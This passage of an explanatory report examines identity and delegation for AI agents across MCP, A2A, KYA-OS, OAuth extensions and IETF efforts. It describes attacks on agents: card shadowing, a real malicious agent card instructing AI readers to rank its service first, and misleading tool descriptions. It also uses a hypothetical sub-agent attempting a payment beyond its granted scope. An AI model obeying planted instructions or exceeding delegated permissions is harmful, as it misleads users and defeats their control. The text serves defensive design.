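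Apart from the omitted fields, the signature covers the whole card, including the address to which clients send work. In an attack called shadowing, someone copies a trusted card and changes only that address. The signature exposes the change if the reader already knows whose key to expect. But if the reader accepts whatever key the header points to, the attacker can sign the altered card with their own key, publish the matching public key and pass the check. Ghumare therefore says that signing protects a card's integrity but doesn't establish identity. The reader still has to decide whether to give work to the organisation behind the key.

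A valid signature also does not show that the card is honest. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) checked 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid agent cards. Two people independently read all of them and, after settling ten disagreements, labelled 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card, for a crypto analysis agent called Einstein, told any AI reading it that Einstein "should be the top recommendation" for certain requests. A signature on that card would confirm only who published it.

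The researchers propose having a separate language model read each card before an agent acts on it. The best model caught 97% of the attacks they planted in real cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the harmless ones. On unmodified cards, GPT-5.5 agreed most closely with the human labels, catching 25 of the 28 bad cards and flagging 5% of the harmless ones. These checks serve a different purpose from a signature, so a careful client would use both.

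Alice's company has a more basic problem, which is that an agent card describes the agent receiving work, not the agent requesting it. The invoice agent can use a signed card to check the sub-agent before handing over the invoices, but the sub-agent identifies its caller by other means, such as an OAuth token. The finance server uses MCP and never needs to check a card.

Signing is also optional. Under the A2A specification, publishers MAY sign their cards and clients SHOULD verify at least one signature before trusting a card. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal paper, points out that an unsigned card still conforms to the specification even if it fails the recipient's policy. The field list in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* likewise doesn't mark `signatures` as required.

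Changing that MAY to a MUST would be a small edit, since the format exists and the Python and JavaScript software kits already include signing and checking tools. The change would be reasonable for agents that deal with strangers, but it would not identify callers, which is necessary for a server to hold them accountable.

### KYA-OS and the delegation credential

KYA-OS (short for "Know Your Agent Operating System" and formerly called MCP-I) is a specification for identity and delegation, not an operating system. It starts by identifying the caller. The identity-verification company Vouched donated it to the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), an industry group that works on identity standards.

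Vouched, which sells identity products and so has an interest in this diagnosis, complains that MCP adopted OAuth's access tokens unchanged. Anyone holding a token can use it, and nothing ties it to the agent's lasting identity or to the chain of people and agents who passed on the authority. That describes MCP's default, and developers can already tie tokens to a key. But a key alone doesn't show how authority passed from a user to a sub-agent, so the complaint is at least partly right.

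KYA-OS gives each agent a decentralised identifier (DID), a W3C identifier format that links to a public key. The agent proves the identifier is its own by signing with the matching private key. No central registry has to issue DIDs, so two companies can check each other's agents without prior arrangement. But anyone can create a DID. By itself, it lets a server recognise a returning key holder, but not determine who that is or what they are allowed to do.

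Permission comes from a separate delegation credential, which a user or organisation signs. According to Vouched, the credential names the agent's DID, lists the exact permissions and sets an expiry date. It can also set limits such as permitted hours of the day or a maximum number of uses. No permission implies another, so `files:read` only allows reading files.

Signed credentials are a big improvement on a pasted key. Alice might sign one that lets the invoice agent read invoices and schedule payments until midnight. The invoice agent would then give the sub-agent a narrower credential that covers only reading invoices. When the sub-agent asks for a payment at 9:14, the finance server checks the chain of credentials back to Alice, finds no permission for payments and refuses.

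It doesn't completely solve the case in which Alice withdraws her permission at eight. A server can check the whole chain without contacting the issuer, which is one attraction of the design, but a signature made at six looks the same at nine. To learn that she has withdrawn permission, the server needs fresh information. Otherwise it has to rely on credentials that expire quickly, which is awkward for an agent that works all evening.

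In the project's code, *kya-os-mcp*, a developer can protect a tool such as a shop's checkout. An agent that calls the tool without a credential gets back a web link. Once a person opens the link and approves, the agent tries again with a new credential that covers only that action. If the person is unavailable, the agent has to wait.

Developers can adopt KYA-OS at three levels. Level 1 accepts identifiers that companies already use, such as OpenID Connect logins. According to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF*, Level 2 requires DID checks and adds revocation and a full check of the delegation when each request is made. The foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* says Level 3 adds lifecycle features for large enterprises. The low entry level should help adoption, but customers learn very little from the claim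 that a product "supports KYA-OS" unless it specifies the level.

The clearest published reason for placing KYA-OS with DIF instead of in MCP is its scope. Vouched says the new name reflects a standard for the full range of agent protocols, "not just MCP". Inside MCP's core, it would have been of little use to an agent that uses only A2A. This explains why KYA-OS stays outside MCP better than it explains the original donation, which came before the name change. DIF also suited a specification built on DIDs, and it already has a task force of several organisations refining the text and building prototypes. 01net's *Vouched and the Decentralized Identity Foundation Launch KYA-OS*, a press release, describes DIF as the specification's owner. MCP's maintainers therefore have no say over its contents, and DIF cannot make MCP developers use it.

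### Signing the messages

A delegation credential shows only what an agent may do, so KYA-OS also has a record of what it did, which the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Protocol Schemas* calls a detached proof. This signature ties one MCP tool request and its response to the agent's identity and current session. If Alice's company later disputed a payment, the finance server could use the proof to show that the invoice agent's key had signed that exact request. An ordinary access token can't do this, because it is the same for every request.

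There is a decent argument for a stricter design that signs every MCP message, including the list of tools a server sends at the start. The descriptions in that list go straight to the language model, so someone who can alter them may be able to mislead the agent. Web encryption protects the list between two machines, but a company may route its MCP traffic through a gateway that decrypts each message and passes it on. The server's signature would still be valid on the other side of the gateway.

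However, every client and server would need a key, and both sides would have to agree on a canonical form for every type of message. Servers would also have to track the messages they had received so they could reject copies. A gateway might sensibly remove dangerous tools from the list, but doing so would break the signature. KYA-OS's narrower approach of signing tool calls looks like the better tradeoff, at least for tools that move money or change records.

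All of these records are identity resources in the general sense, but neither protocol seems to have an SEP or draft titled "identity resource". So MCP's maintainers haven't accepted or rejected the idea under that name.

### What the protocols cannot express

People who want more in the core can also cite *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026), which examines whether a group of agents could use the existing protocols to make a decision together. Their example is five agents deciding whether a system design meets a company's compliance rules. Kang and Diponegoro derived six things such a group needs from organisational theory, research on multi-agent systems and regulatory standards. They read five specifications as of June 2026 and marked each need as supported, partial or absent.

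| Protocol | Membership | Structured debate | Voting | Recording dissent | Escalation to a human | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| A2A | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| ACP (IBM's protocol for messages between agents) | Partial | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| ANP (routes messages between agents) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
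| ERC-8004 (agent registries on the Ethereum blockchain) | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial |

No protocol fully supports any of the six, and the best one partially supports two.

A few of these marks are debatable. A2A is marked "absent" for escalation to a human, yet version 1.0 lets an agent pause a task until someone supplies a credential or approval, and pass the request up a chain of agents. That seems to meet the study's definition of "partial". MCP's only "partial" is based partly on its sessions, which the July 2026 release removed. The study also scores ACP separately, although ACP had merged into A2A ten months before the cut-off.

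Kang and Diponegoro list identity among the things that current protocols already handle, and they study what should be added on top of it. Their results still give some support to building identity into the core protocol. A vote among five agents means little if one company secretly runs three of them under different names, so voting would need much stronger proof of identity than either protocol now requires.

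The paper also notes that A2A's extension system could carry all six features, but that after more than six months nobody had proposed an extension for any of them. This fits the prediction that optional features don't get built, but it would fit equally well if very few companies want their agents to vote.

### What if the design is wrong?

The main objection to a core identity feature is that the first design will probably contain mistakes, which are hard to correct in a core specification. A2A's last big revision, version 1.0, gives some idea of the disruption. It renamed methods and task states and changed how programs tell one kind of message from another. Ghumare says it broke every parser (the code that reads incoming messages) written for version 0.3. The project maintains kits in six languages, and they don't all support a new version at the same time. The JavaScript kit's support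 for 1.0 wasn't generally available until July 2026, four months after the specification froze.

Identity would be harder to change than the name of a task state. A new card format would require publishers to sign their cards again. Credentials also spread to places that a protocol's maintainers can't reach, such as issuers' databases and companies' audit archives. Many servers would keep accepting the old format for years to avoid cutting off customers, and attackers would look for those servers.

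KYA-OS's published schemas, for example, include a handshake that sets up a session between client and server. If MCP had put that handshake in its core in 2025, its maintainers would have had to either redesign identity in 2026 to remove sessions, or keep sessions because identity depended on them.

Supporters can reply that MCP's maintainers have already moved one feature, Tasks, out of the core. But the maintainers had labelled Tasks experimental from the start, and no outside issuers had built a business around it. The maintainers could label an identity feature experimental too, although it would then fall short of the firm requirement supporters want.

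A better reply is to standardise the identity field but let the credential inside it vary. The core protocol could require every request to include a field that either names the credential's format or states that the caller has none. A2A's signature header already does something similar by naming the signing method, so publishers can switch methods without a new version of the protocol. A weather service could ignore the field, while a finance server could refuse any payment request without a credential it trusts. If a format proved flawed, servers could stop accepting it without any change to the core protocol.

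This seems to be the most defensible version of the view, but it would change very little if most servers accepted "none". If the core required servers to reject "none", it would shut out people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, and possibly anyone who runs an agent on their own computer. Chan and colleagues saw the second problem in 2024 and suggested a service like Let's Encrypt, which automated issuing website security certificates. It would be unwise to make the field compulsory for everyone before a similar service existed for agents.

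The same paper's main comparison also weakens the claim that optional features stay rare. HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, became normal without central enforcement. Chan and colleagues attribute this to growing awareness of its benefits and to pressure from browsers and search engines, which put sites that didn't use it at a disadvantage. A handful of large AI companies could put similar pressure on others to adopt agent identity, whether or not it is in the core protocol.

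## The case for adding existing identity standards as optional extensions

MCP's maintainers are relying on a gradual approach. They want to add identity standards that other engineers have already tested to MCP as optional extensions, then move into the core only those that work well in practice. In their August 2026 roadmap post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), they say they want servers to recognise agents by a method "built on existing standards rather than pasted API keys and long-lived tokens".

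### Why the maintainers want a small core

Much of their argument is that a core requirement adds work for every developer. In March 2026 the maintainers expected most of their work for large companies to arrive as extensions. They wrote in that month's roadmap post, "Enterprise needs are real, but they shouldn't make the base protocol heavier" (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Mistakes in the core also last a long time. One of the project's design principles is that removing anything from the specification is nearly impossible. Large implementers complained that supporting old versions indefinitely was "corrosive tech debt", according to the Model Context Protocol's deprecation proposal. The maintainers have since adopted a policy that gives developers at least 12 months before a deprecated feature is removed, so removal is now possible but slow. A failed extension does much less damage,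 because only the developers who chose it have to remove it.

Extensions also serve as a trial. *Understanding MCP Extensions* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) explains that the maintainers treat an extension's popularity as a sign that the feature may belong in the core.

People have been attacking and repairing OAuth since 2012, and many companies already run OAuth servers and employ people who understand them. A new design for agents would start without these advantages. API Evangelist (2026), a site about the design of programming interfaces, praises the roadmap for "refusing to invent" and notes that every identity mechanism on it already exists.

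Some of these "existing standards" are unfinished. The identity assertion grant, one mechanism on the list, is still an IETF draft. MCP's core text also cites version 00 of the IETF draft on client metadata documents, which had reached version 02 by August. The maintainers are reusing other people's work, and some of it may still change.

### From no authorization to the August roadmap

MCP had no authorization framework when Anthropic released it in November 2024. *From Humans at the Screen to Processes in the Cloud*, an August 2026 essay on the protocol's history, explains that MCP was designed for a developer at a computer, approving tool calls by hand. The March 2025 revision added an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1 and a better way to run servers remotely.

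In June 2025, MCP's maintainers addressed the problem of tokens that worked in too many places by requiring a client to name the server it wants a token for, according to WorkOS (2026), which sells login software. Descope, another login vendor, says the revision also stopped clients from falling back on default login addresses. An MCP server must now publish a file that points to its authorization server.

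The November 2025 release added client metadata documents and two authorization extensions. One lets a program log in as itself, and the other lets an employer's login system approve access.

The July 2026 release made six repairs, including a defence against the mix-up attack. Suppose Alice's agent uses the finance server and a free currency converter, and an attacker controls the converter's authorization server. The attacker confuses the client about which of the two authorization servers it is using. Alice approves access on the genuine finance login page, but the client sends the resulting one-time code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token. The attack requires a client that uses several authorization servers, one of them hostile, as Duende Software's *Hardening OAuth in MCP Release Candidate* (2026) explains, and MCP clients often use several.

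The defence is the issuer check, in which the client compares the issuer's name in the reply with the one it recorded before opening the browser. The two must match character for character, so even an extra slash at the end fails the check. The check gives no protection if the client got the expected name from an unreliable source.

Another fix covers a server's request for extra permission partway through a job. The client should request the new permission together with all the permissions it requested before, so that it doesn't lose any. This is sensible for reliability, but an agent's token can accumulate permissions as the job goes on. If the new permission needs a person's approval, the job also stops until Alice returns.

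The remaining, smaller repairs tie a client's credentials to the authorization server that issued them, make clients that use the older registration method declare whether they are web or desktop programs, and clarify how to find the right authorization server and ask for refresh tokens. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) points out that none of the six repairs is a new idea in OAuth. The repairs left authorization optional, although *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) had described OAuth 2.1 as a requirement in the release candidate.

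The security company Tigera objects in Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* that these changes only improve how a client authenticates to a server, while agent identity, delegation and audit remain outside the specification. The August roadmap took up the first two of these. In December 2026 the pieces stood as follows:

| Piece | What it adds | Status in MCP |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth login with audience and issuer checks | A person approves access in a browser | Core, for developers who implement authorization |
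| Client metadata documents (SEP-991) | A published description of the client | Core, as a SHOULD |
| Client credentials (SEP-1046) | A program logs in as itself | Official extension |
| Enterprise-managed authorization (SEP-990) | The employer's login system approves access | Official extension, stable |
| Server cards (SEP-2127) | A published description of the server | Extension; proposal final |
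| Proof of possession, or DPoP (SEP-1932) | Ties a token to a key | Draft |
| Workload identity federation (SEP-1933) | Replaces a stored secret with a short-lived identity | Draft |
| Token exchange | Records both the user and the agent | On the roadmap, with no agreed MCP rules |

SEP-1932 had reached conformance testing by July, but the November roadmap still listed DPoP as something to finalise.

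### Replacing the stored secret

Together, these standards could resolve most of the questions that Alice's finance server faced at 9:14 p.m. The new identity working group has the job of combining them into one procedure, but no MCP document does so yet. The sequence below is one plausible way to do it.

They all use JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which are short, signed lists of named fields. Real tokens use web addresses for most of the names and count time in seconds, but the examples use short names and clock times.

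With the client credentials extension, the company could register the invoice agent and store a secret in its settings. This is better than pasting in Alice's API key, because the finance server would identify the agent as the caller. But the secret is still a long-lived string that anyone can copy.

Workload identity federation removes the secret. The cloud platform knows which programs it is running, so it can sign a statement like this one for the invoice agent:

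```json
{
  "iss": "company-cloud",
  "sub": "agent-4821",
  "aud": "finance-login",
  "iat": "18:00",
  "exp": "18:05",
  "jti": "b61f"
}
```

The `iss` field names the issuer, `sub` the agent and `aud` the intended recipient. The next two fields give the time of issue and the expiry time, and `jti` is a serial number. The agent sends the statement to `finance-login`, the finance server's authorization server, which does the following:

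1. It looks up `company-cloud` in a list of issuers that an administrator has approved. Without this check, anyone could set up an issuer and vouch for their own agent.
2. It fetches that issuer's public key and checks the signature. If it skipped this step, an attacker could simply type in the invoice agent's name.
3. It confirms that `aud` contains its own name. Otherwise another service that had received a statement from the agent could reuse it to get into the finance system.
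4. It checks the expiry time, so that a copy in last month's log file is useless.

If the checks pass, it issues a short-lived access token. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes this arrangement, which the company already offers for the Claude API.

Pieter Kasselman, who co-chairs the IETF's working group on workload identity, opened the MCP proposal in December 2025. When sceptics accused him of duplicating existing work, he replied that the proposal only combined an existing OAuth standard for signed statements with OpenID's method for finding an issuer's keys.

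Paul Carleton, one of the two Core Maintainers in charge of MCP's identity work, observes in *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026) that the employee who creates an agent usually can't issue credentials for it. Companies therefore end up sharing one credential among all their agents. To avoid this, his design has an administrator approve the agent platform once, after which a new agent can get a token on its first visit without registering. The platform must use a separate issuer for each customer so that one customer's agents can't pass as another's.

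Carleton calls the draft exploratory, and most of its sections are placeholders. Under the draft, a thief who copies the signed statement can use it until it expires, since nothing ties it to a key. The draft also has no message for announcing that the company has retired an agent, so the platform just stops signing statements and waits for existing tokens to expire. More importantly for Alice, the draft covers only agents that act for themselves and leaves agents that act for a user to later documents.

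### The employer's login system approves

The identity assertion grant involves a user and is the basis of the enterprise-managed authorization extension, which replaces the usual browser approval with a decision by the employer's login system. Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion*, a guide for Python developers, divides the process into two requests.

In the first, the invoice agent's client shows the login system that Alice has signed in and asks for a grant to use the finance server. The login system applies the company's policy. Perhaps everyone in accounts may use the invoice agent, but contractors may not. If the answer is no, the login system never issues a grant and the client has nothing to present. If the answer is yes, the client receives something like this:

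```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "finance-login",
  "client_id": "invoice-app",
  "scope": "invoices:read payments:schedule",
  "exp": "18:05"
}
```

In the second request, the client exchanges the grant for an access token at `finance-login`. `finance-login` repeats the four checks from the previous step and also confirms that the client presenting the grant is the one named in `client_id`. Without that check, another program that obtained the grant could use it.

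According to SEP-990, the Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the extension, employees no longer have to connect each service by hand, and administrators can see and control which MCP servers people use. Administrators can also cut off access in one place, although tokens already issued still work until they expire.

But the employer now gives the consent that Alice used to give. The grant shows that company policy lets Alice's agent schedule payments, but not that she asked for any tonight. This is probably fine for an ordinary finance department, since the invoices and the money belong to the company, but it would be a poor way to handle someone's personal bank account.

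### Recording both Alice and the agent

The finance server still needs to identify which agent is acting for Alice. Token exchange, an IETF standard from 2020, can put both in one token. The invoice agent sends `finance-login` two tokens, one representing Alice and one representing itself. In return it gets a new token with Alice in the `sub` field and the agent in a field called `act`, short for actor.

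The sub-agent needs another exchange. First, the invoice agent gets a token that is addressed to the sub-agent and allows it only to read invoices. The sub-agent takes that token to `finance-login` with its own signed statement and receives this:

```json
{
  "iss": "finance-login",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-5077",
    "act": { "sub": "agent-4821" }
  },
  "aud": "finance-server",
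  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "exp": "21:20"
}
```

The token now shows that agent 5077 (the sub-agent) is making the request, that agent 4821 (the invoice agent) gave it the work, and that both are acting for Alice. When the sub-agent tries to schedule a payment through the finance server at 9:14, the server checks `scope`, which only permits reading invoices, and rejects the request. The server's log records Alice and both agents, whereas with the pasted key it recorded only Alice's account.

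None of this happens automatically. If the invoice agent forwarded its own token, the sub-agent could schedule payments too. `finance-login` also has to ensure that each new token carries no more permission than the last, because the standard doesn't guarantee it. Under the standard, servers base their decisions on the user and the current actor and treat earlier actors as information only, so a company that wanted to block any request that had passed through a particular agent would have to write that rule itself.

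Alice's change of mind at eight is easier to handle than with a pasted key. If the company's login system stops approving new tokens for the task and each token lasts ten minutes, the agents lose access by 8:10, assuming nobody gave them a long-lived refresh token. Alice also needs a way to tell the login system she has changed her mind, and none of these standards provides one.

### Making a stolen token useless

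All the access tokens discussed so far work for whoever holds them, like a hotel keycard. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, a 2023 IETF standard by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, fixes this by tying a token to a private key that never leaves the client.

The invoice agent creates a pair of keys and proves to `finance-login` that it holds the private one. `finance-login` then adds a fingerprint of the public key to the access token, in a field called `cnf`. With every request, the agent sends the token and a fresh proof, which it signs with the private key. The finance server checks several fields:

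| What the server checks | What fails if it doesn't |
|---|---|
| The key that signed the proof matches the fingerprint in `cnf` | A thief can use the stolen token with a key of their own |
| `ath`, a fingerprint of the access token, matches the token in the request | A proof made for one token works with another |
| `htm` and `htu`, the type of request and the address, match the request | A proof captured at one address works at another |
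| `iat` is recent and the server hasn't seen this `jti` before | A thief can resend a captured request |

So a stranger who finds the token in a log file can't use it. DPoP has also had some testing outside MCP. WorkOS reports that the social network Bluesky requires it for every authorized request and that FAPI 2.0, a security standard for open banking, allows it as one of two ways to tie tokens to a client.

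A DPoP proof covers the address of a request but not its contents. This gap matters more for MCP than for most web services. Many web services use different addresses for reading invoices and making payments, so a proof for one wouldn't work for the other. An MCP client sends all its tool calls to the same address, so someone who controlled a gateway between the agent and the finance server could change `list_unpaid_invoices` to a payment without invalidating the proof. Signing each tool call, as KYA-OS does, would expose the change. DPoP is still well worth having, because leaked tokens are a much more common problem than hostile gateways inside a company's own network.

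It also can't help if an attacker takes over the agent itself, since the agent will sign whatever the attacker wants.

### Client metadata documents and server cards

Client metadata documents are the closest thing to an identity resource in MCP's core. Under SEP-991, the document's web address serves as the client's `client_id`. According to Model Context Protocol, the document must repeat that address exactly and give the client's name, its authentication method, and the addresses to which the authorization server may return users.

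With this approach, clients no longer have to register separately with every authorization server. The authorization server can also check the file at the web address, which only someone who controls that address can publish. A client that runs on a company's own server can go further by publishing a public key and signing its login requests.

Desktop programs can't easily do this, because every user would have a copy of the same private key. The sample file from Model Context Protocol (2026) sets the authentication method to "none" and sends the user back to an address on their own computer. The file identifies a published application but not the copy that is running, so a malicious program on Alice's laptop could give the same `client_id`, wait at a similar address and gain access if she clicks "approve".

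*MCP Server Cards (Experimental Extension)*, an earlier draft, lists a server's name, version and description among the card's contents, so that a client can learn about the server before connecting. Like A2A's agent card, a server card does not identify the caller.

The card's history is good evidence for testing features outside the core. The card was first proposed for the core specification, then relaunched as an experimental extension. The draft placed it at one standard location. The final version, which Lumar's *MCP server card* dates to 6 October 2026, reserves a different location and doesn't recommend the first. If the original design had gone into the core, every server that had adopted it would have had to support both locations or move its card. Because the card was still an experimental extension, only early testers had to change anything.

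### The rules for extensions

SEP-2133 set up the extension system that makes such trials possible. *Extensions* (Alexander, 2025) presents it as a way to experiment without forcing every implementation to adopt the result. Every extension is off until a developer turns it on. A client lists the extensions it supports in each request, and a server lists its own when a client requests the list.

If only one side supports an extension, that side must either fall back on the core protocol or refuse the request. Alice's finance server could therefore reject every client that lacks an authorization extension. This is important to the maintainers' case because individual servers can require extensions that the protocol leaves optional.

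Under the current rules in Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions*, an extension has to meet a higher standard at each stage. Experimental extensions can change at any time. To enter beta, an extension needs a working version in at least one official software kit. To become stable, it needs a conformance test and two independent implementations, a client and a server, that work together. A stable extension changes only when a new version of the core comes out. It can move into the core through a standards-track SEP, and the maintainers hope Tasks will do so.

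### OAuth assumes a person is present

The most awkward objection comes from a maintainer roundtable in Amsterdam with David Soria Parra and Nick Cooper, who both vote on MCP proposals, and engineers from Google and the infrastructure company Solo.io. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's October 2026 write-up, *Maintainer Roundtable at AGNTCon*, the panelists agreed that OAuth 2.1 is "human-centric" and that the industry needs new building blocks for agent identity.

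They reasoned that people go through a slow, careful approval process and then keep broad access for a long time, while agents need quick access to very little, with an easy way to revoke it. This seems to conflict with a roadmap built on existing standards. But the write-up doesn't attribute the view to individual speakers, and the roadmap includes a commitment to help OAuth's standards groups develop what agents need, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks.

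OAuth also covers more than the browser approval that MCP started with. Its 2012 version already let programs log in as themselves, and none of the exchanges in Alice's example needs her to be at a screen. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers can apply or extend existing standards for agents without defining new protocols. Its co-authors include employees of OpenAI, Okta and Zscaler. Several of these companies sell identity products or already use the standards, so they have a commercial reason to prefer existing standards, but they also know them well.

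The panel's criticism is strongest on narrow permissions. A scope such as `payments:schedule` would let the invoice agent schedule any payment to anyone. Alice wants something closer to "pay these 14 invoices, up to $40,000 in total". OAuth has had a standard for such detailed permissions since 2023, but it isn't among the roadmap's named deliverables. Adding it would probably help Alice's company more than inventing a new kind of identity.

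At the roundtable, Idit Levine of Solo.io was less worried about the agents she runs in a sandbox than about those she doesn't run, such as an unsupervised agent that a teenager sets loose on sensitive systems. Nobody can make that agent carry a credential. Servers can refuse requests without one, but this protects only the servers that have turned the check on.

### Optional parts may not work together

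The argument over optional features also arose with OAuth. Eran Hammer, the first lead author of OAuth 2.0, resigned in July 2012, a few months before the IETF published it, and had his name removed from the document. In a blog post called *OAuth 2.0 and the Road to Hell*, he complained that web companies and enterprise software vendors had failed to agree and had left too many decisions open, so two products could both follow the standard and still be unable to work together. He also objected to replacing the signed requests of OAuth 1.0 with tokens that anyone who obtained them could use.

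Hammer had a good case on both points. The published standard itself warns that its many optional components will probably lead to many implementations that don't interoperate. DPoP, which ties tokens to a key again, was published 11 years after he left.

The maintainers can reply that MCP has removed many of OAuth's choices. It uses a subset of each standard and turns several options into requirements. For example, a client MUST name the server it wants a token for, even if the authorization server ignores the information. Conformance tests should also catch some of the differences that OAuth 2.0 left for developers to discover.

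These replies work better for the core than for extensions. Arcade, which sells tools for connecting agents to services, complains that no client has to support any extension, so developers face a stable core with a constantly changing layer on top. Arcade also says an extension's name changes whenever a new version breaks old software, but since a rule change this autumn the name normally stays the same. Its larger point still holds because, according to MCP's own documentation, support for the authorization extensions varies by client. A finance server that required DPoP today would turn away many customers whose software doesn't support it.

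The maintainers' popularity test is also a poor fit for security. MCP Apps spread quickly because users can see a chart or a form in their chat window. Users don't see DPoP, and client developers do much of the work for the benefit of the services they call. Low adoption might therefore mean that an identity extension is unnecessary, or only that the developers who have to implement it gain little from it.

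The issuer check in the July release is a better model. The maintainers recommended it for authorization servers and said they expected to make it compulsory, which gave developers a clear warning and time to prepare. For DPoP, the maintainers promise in the roadmap to finish the specification and push for "widespread adoption", but they don't say how much adoption would be enough or when they might require it. Setting a date for deciding whether to require DPoP would answer much of Hammer's complaint and still leave time to find mistakes.

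### Losing the user after two hops

An agent that receives work over A2A and then calls an MCP server is two hops from the user. Trent (2026), in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, argues that the user's identity is usually lost at this point. Many companies send their agents' requests through a gateway, which often logs in to the MCP server with its own account, so the server can identify only the gateway. If the gateway's account can export 50,000 customer records, so can any agent behind it, whatever the user's own permissions are.

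MCP forbids forwarding the user's original token, because a token made for one server shouldn't work at another. Trent instead prefers token exchange at each hop, with the user in `sub` and the agent in `act`. He advises buyers to ask vendors to show them the token that leaves the gateway.

The roadmap includes a remedy for the two-hop problem, but it works only if every hop uses it. The identity assertion draft also forbids an agent from reusing the same grant further down the chain. If the sub-agent belonged to another company, `finance-login` would have to trust that company's issuer before it could accept the sub-agent's signed statement. The MCP maintainers can write rules for the sub-agent's call to the finance server, but not for the invoice agent's handoff to the sub-agent, which runs over A2A. Neither protocol currently requires a token exchange for that handoff.

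## The case for leaving agent identity to the IETF and the identity bodies

Neither MCP nor A2A can write that rule for the other, so people who want one rule to cover an agent across protocols look outside both projects. An agent may reach a database over MCP, another agent over A2A and a bank through an ordinary web interface in one evening. If each protocol had its own credential, Alice's company would have to issue the same agent several credentials and remember to cancel them all.

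OAuth is the best evidence for this view. The IETF published version 2.0 twelve years before MCP existed, and both agent protocols now use it. An organiser of the IETF's early meetings on agents argued in *Agentic AI communications* (IETF, January 2026) that standards written this way usually reach further than one vendor's work.

The IETF also charges no membership dues, though large firms still have advantages there, such as being able to pay more easily for meeting registration and travel. The IETF (2026) counted 1,224 people on site at its July meeting in Vienna and 555 online.

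### From Montreal to Vienna

The IETF usually holds a "birds of a feather" session (BoF) before it creates a working group, to find out whether people agree on the problem and will do the work. The steering group then decides whether to approve a charter, the document that sets the working group's scope.

The work on agents began with an informal meeting in Montreal in November 2025, which 125 people attended in person and about as many online. In January, Raggett (2026) forwarded a proposed charter to a W3C list. The charter would have used existing protocols such as A2A as the baseline for a new agent protocol. A session in March compared the competing efforts but wasn't meant to form a group, according to the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*.

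*Agent Communication Protocols* (Krishnan, 2026) requested a July session, called agentproto, that could lead to a working group. Three of the nine proponents work for Huawei, and others work for Alibaba, China Mobile, Cisco and Nokia. None is listed as working for Anthropic, which started MCP, or Google, which started A2A, so neither company was leading the effort.

By then the plan had changed. The proponents wanted a session protocol to run underneath MCP and A2A and keep long conversations going across text, voice and video. They also wanted a framework document explaining how the protocol would fit with existing standards.

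The draft charter in the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026) slides explained well why an agent needs an identity separate from its user's. With one, a company could revoke the agent's access without revoking the user's, limit the agent to some of the user's permissions, and tell their actions apart in an audit. These reasons closely match what went wrong with Alice's pasted key. Under the charter, agentproto would have left the design of the identity to two existing IETF groups: OAuth, and Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), which works on identities for running programs.

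### The questions put to the room

On 23 July the chairs asked for a show of hands on eight questions. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) give these results:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
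| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a group form, with a charter based on this draft? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Will you help write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Will you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Among those who answered each question, 73% wanted a group based on the draft charter, but 61% rejected its scope. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the presenters, warned against confusing "is it correct" with "is it complete". That confusion may explain some of the "no" answers, but several speakers wanted to narrow the scope, not add to it.

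The last row is a worse sign for the proponents. More than three times as many people offered to write or review documents as offered to implement the result, and only 110 people answered the question about implementing.

The shows of hands were not binding and couldn't change agentproto's status, which the IETF had listed as "Not chartered yet" before the meeting. The chairs took the results and the argument about scope back to a mailing list.

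### Why people rejected the scope

Much of the argument was about sessions, which MCP was due to remove in a release five days later. Maxwell Gerber asked how a new session layer would work with a protocol that was removing them. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the MCP and A2A communities would rebuild on that layer when they already handled sessions and context at scale. Jonathan Rosenberg, a proponent, took MCP's trouble with sessions as evidence that a new protocol was needed.

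(A co-chair compiled the minutes with Anthropic's Claude Code from notes, chat and slides, and marked the speakers' names as provisional. The attributions are therefore a little less certain than the counts.)

As an alternative, Ted Hardie thought the real job was to carry context (information about the task) from one party to the next across organisations that don't automatically trust each other. Calls and video chats mostly connect fixed endpoints, whereas an agent's context has to move with the task. Rosenberg liked this framing. Brian Trammell agreed that the IETF could do something useful but wanted a much smaller scope, limited to the few building blocks that agents need and other programs don't.

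People also disagreed about the framework document. Hardie wanted to write it first. Stephen Farrell suggested dropping it and waiting for others to build a proof of concept, because the authorization information that agents would pass around was very complicated and nobody had shown it could be handled safely. Eliot Lear recalled an earlier framework the IETF had published that arguably no one ever deployed.

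Very little of this was about whether agents should have identities, so the vote on scope is weak evidence against doing identity work at the IETF. It is decent evidence, though, that the IETF struggles to agree on a broad new architecture for agents.

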